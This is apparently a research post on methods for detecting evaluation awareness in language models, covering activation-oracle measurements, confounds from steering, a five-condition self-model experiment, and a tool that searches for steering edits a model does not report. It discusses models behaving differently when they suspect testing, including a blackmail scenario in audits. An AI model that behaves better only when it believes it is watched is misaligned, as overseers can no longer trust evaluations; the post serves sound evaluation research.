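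Anthropic looked for unspoken suspicion of being tested in Opus 4.6 with an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words. On the blackmail scenario, steering almost eliminated spoken awareness of being tested and substantially reduced unspoken awareness, but the remaining unspoken rate was still fairly high. The scenario is contrived, so the prompt itself could explain the remaining rate. The threshold was also low, since a transcript counted as aware if the oracle mentioned a test on just one of 50 sampled tokens. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test on 2% of tokens, independently, it would flag 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64% of transcripts.

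No one has shown that a model changes its behaviour because it inferred from an edit that it was being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* shows that a model can act as if it is being tested while saying so less often. But the vector in that experiment represented the test context directly, so the model did not have to infer a test from the presence of steering.

In the Claude audits, steering made behaviour worse on average, whereas we would expect a model that becomes more careful when it notices an edit to behave better. Noticing the edit could still have had a smaller effect that the average hides. If losing evaluation awareness raised a misalignment score by 5 points and noticing the edit lowered it by 2, the researcher would see a rise of 3 and underestimate the misbehaviour.

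The effect also shrinks if each step happens only some of the time. Suppose the model detects the edit in 20% of runs, infers in half of those that it is being tested, and changes its behaviour in 30% of the runs where it makes that inference. Then only 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 3% of runs are affected.

To check whether a model infers from steering that it is in a test, a researcher could tell it in one prompt that the developer steers models only in tests, and in another that the developer also steers them in ordinary use. Each prompt also needs unsteered runs, since mentioning tests may affect behaviour without an edit. If the model does make this inference, the edit should increase its caution more under the first prompt than under the second.

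### A self-model test with five conditions

Tests of a model's self-model have the same problem. In the earlier example, the model answers a factual question, then rates how sure it is from 0 to 100. Its usual rating is 60, so the rating can move up or down.

The researcher computes an uncertainty vector from the difference between activations on questions the model finds hard and easy. After the answer, but before the rating, the researcher edits the activations in one of five ways:

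1. Leave them unchanged.
2. Add a random vector as long as the uncertainty vector.
3. Patch in a natural state from a different question that the model answers with the same certainty.
4. Add the uncertainty vector.
5. Repeat the fourth condition at several positive and negative strengths.

The table gives the ratings that three hypotheses predict. The numbers are illustrative.

| Condition | The model reads its own certainty | Any disturbance makes the model hesitant | The vector directly favours low ratings |
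|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Random vector | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Natural patch | 60 | 40 if the model notices the wrong context, otherwise 60 | 60 |
| Uncertainty vector at strength 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Strengths −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 80, 70, 60, 50, 40 | 40, 50, 60, 50, 40 | 80, 70, 60, 50, 40 |

Steering with the uncertainty vector at a single strength can't separate the hypotheses. Adding negative strengths helps because a model that reacts to any disturbance should become less sure whether the strength is positive or negative. The natural patch tests whether the model reacts to a state that is ordinary by itself but wrong for this question. A model that becomes hesitant because the edit suggests it is being tested would also match the middle column of predictions, but the pattern should change with what the prompt says about steering.

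The five conditions do not show whether the model is reading its own certainty or the vector is making low numbers more likely. To distinguish these, the researcher needs to ask another question with the same scale, such as how certain a character in a story is. If the ratings for the character fall by the same amount, the model's low rating of its own certainty is poor evidence of a self-model.

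The random vector should match the uncertainty vector in both length and effect on later layers, or a null result will mean little. The natural patch may create real uncertainty by giving the model conflicting information, in which case a lower rating would be accurate. Asking the model the question many times with the edit in place would show whether its answers had become less consistent.

Detecting small effects takes many runs. If ratings have a standard deviation of 15, an experiment needs about 140 runs in each of two conditions for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between them at the usual 5% significance level.

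### Searching for unreported strengths

Another approach is to choose an edit that changes the model's behaviour but that the model doesn't report. A prototype tool searches for such edits. At each layer, it first finds the strongest edit that leaves the model coherent and able to answer simple questions. It then tests several fractions of that strength, and a judge model scores how much the steered concept influences open-ended answers such as short stories.

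Its developer tried three concepts on Gemma 3 27B (garlic, silk and wrists), chosen for their detection and report rates in earlier work. Steering with silk at layer 29, at 85% of the maximum strength, influenced the answers by 48.2% on the judge's scale and had a measured detection rate of 0%. Garlic had no comparable setting. Almost every edit that influenced the answers by more than 30% had a detection rate above 90%. The wrists results were too imprecise to establish a usable setting.

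The 0% for silk is weak evidence that the edit went unnoticed. The tool begins the model's answer with a claim to have detected an injected thought, then checks whether the model names the right concept. A model that noticed the edit but guessed "apple", as Qwen3-235B often did, would count as having missed it. On Qwen3-32B, the tool recorded only one correct identification in 14,040 trials, but the edits also had little influence on that model's answers.

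When a developer searches many settings, some may show no correct answers just by chance. If the true rate of correct naming were 5% at every setting, about 21% of the settings would show no correct answers in 30 trials each. The developer would need to test the chosen setting again on new prompts.

Some models carry a detection signal in their middle layers that does not appear in their answers, so even a true report rate of zero would not show that the model failed to detect the edit. A search that rewards low report rates might select edits that suppress the report but leave this signal intact. The developer has not yet checked the silk setting with interpretability tools. Such a check should compare the middle layers with and without the edit, and measure whether the edit makes the model more likely to represent the conversation as a test.
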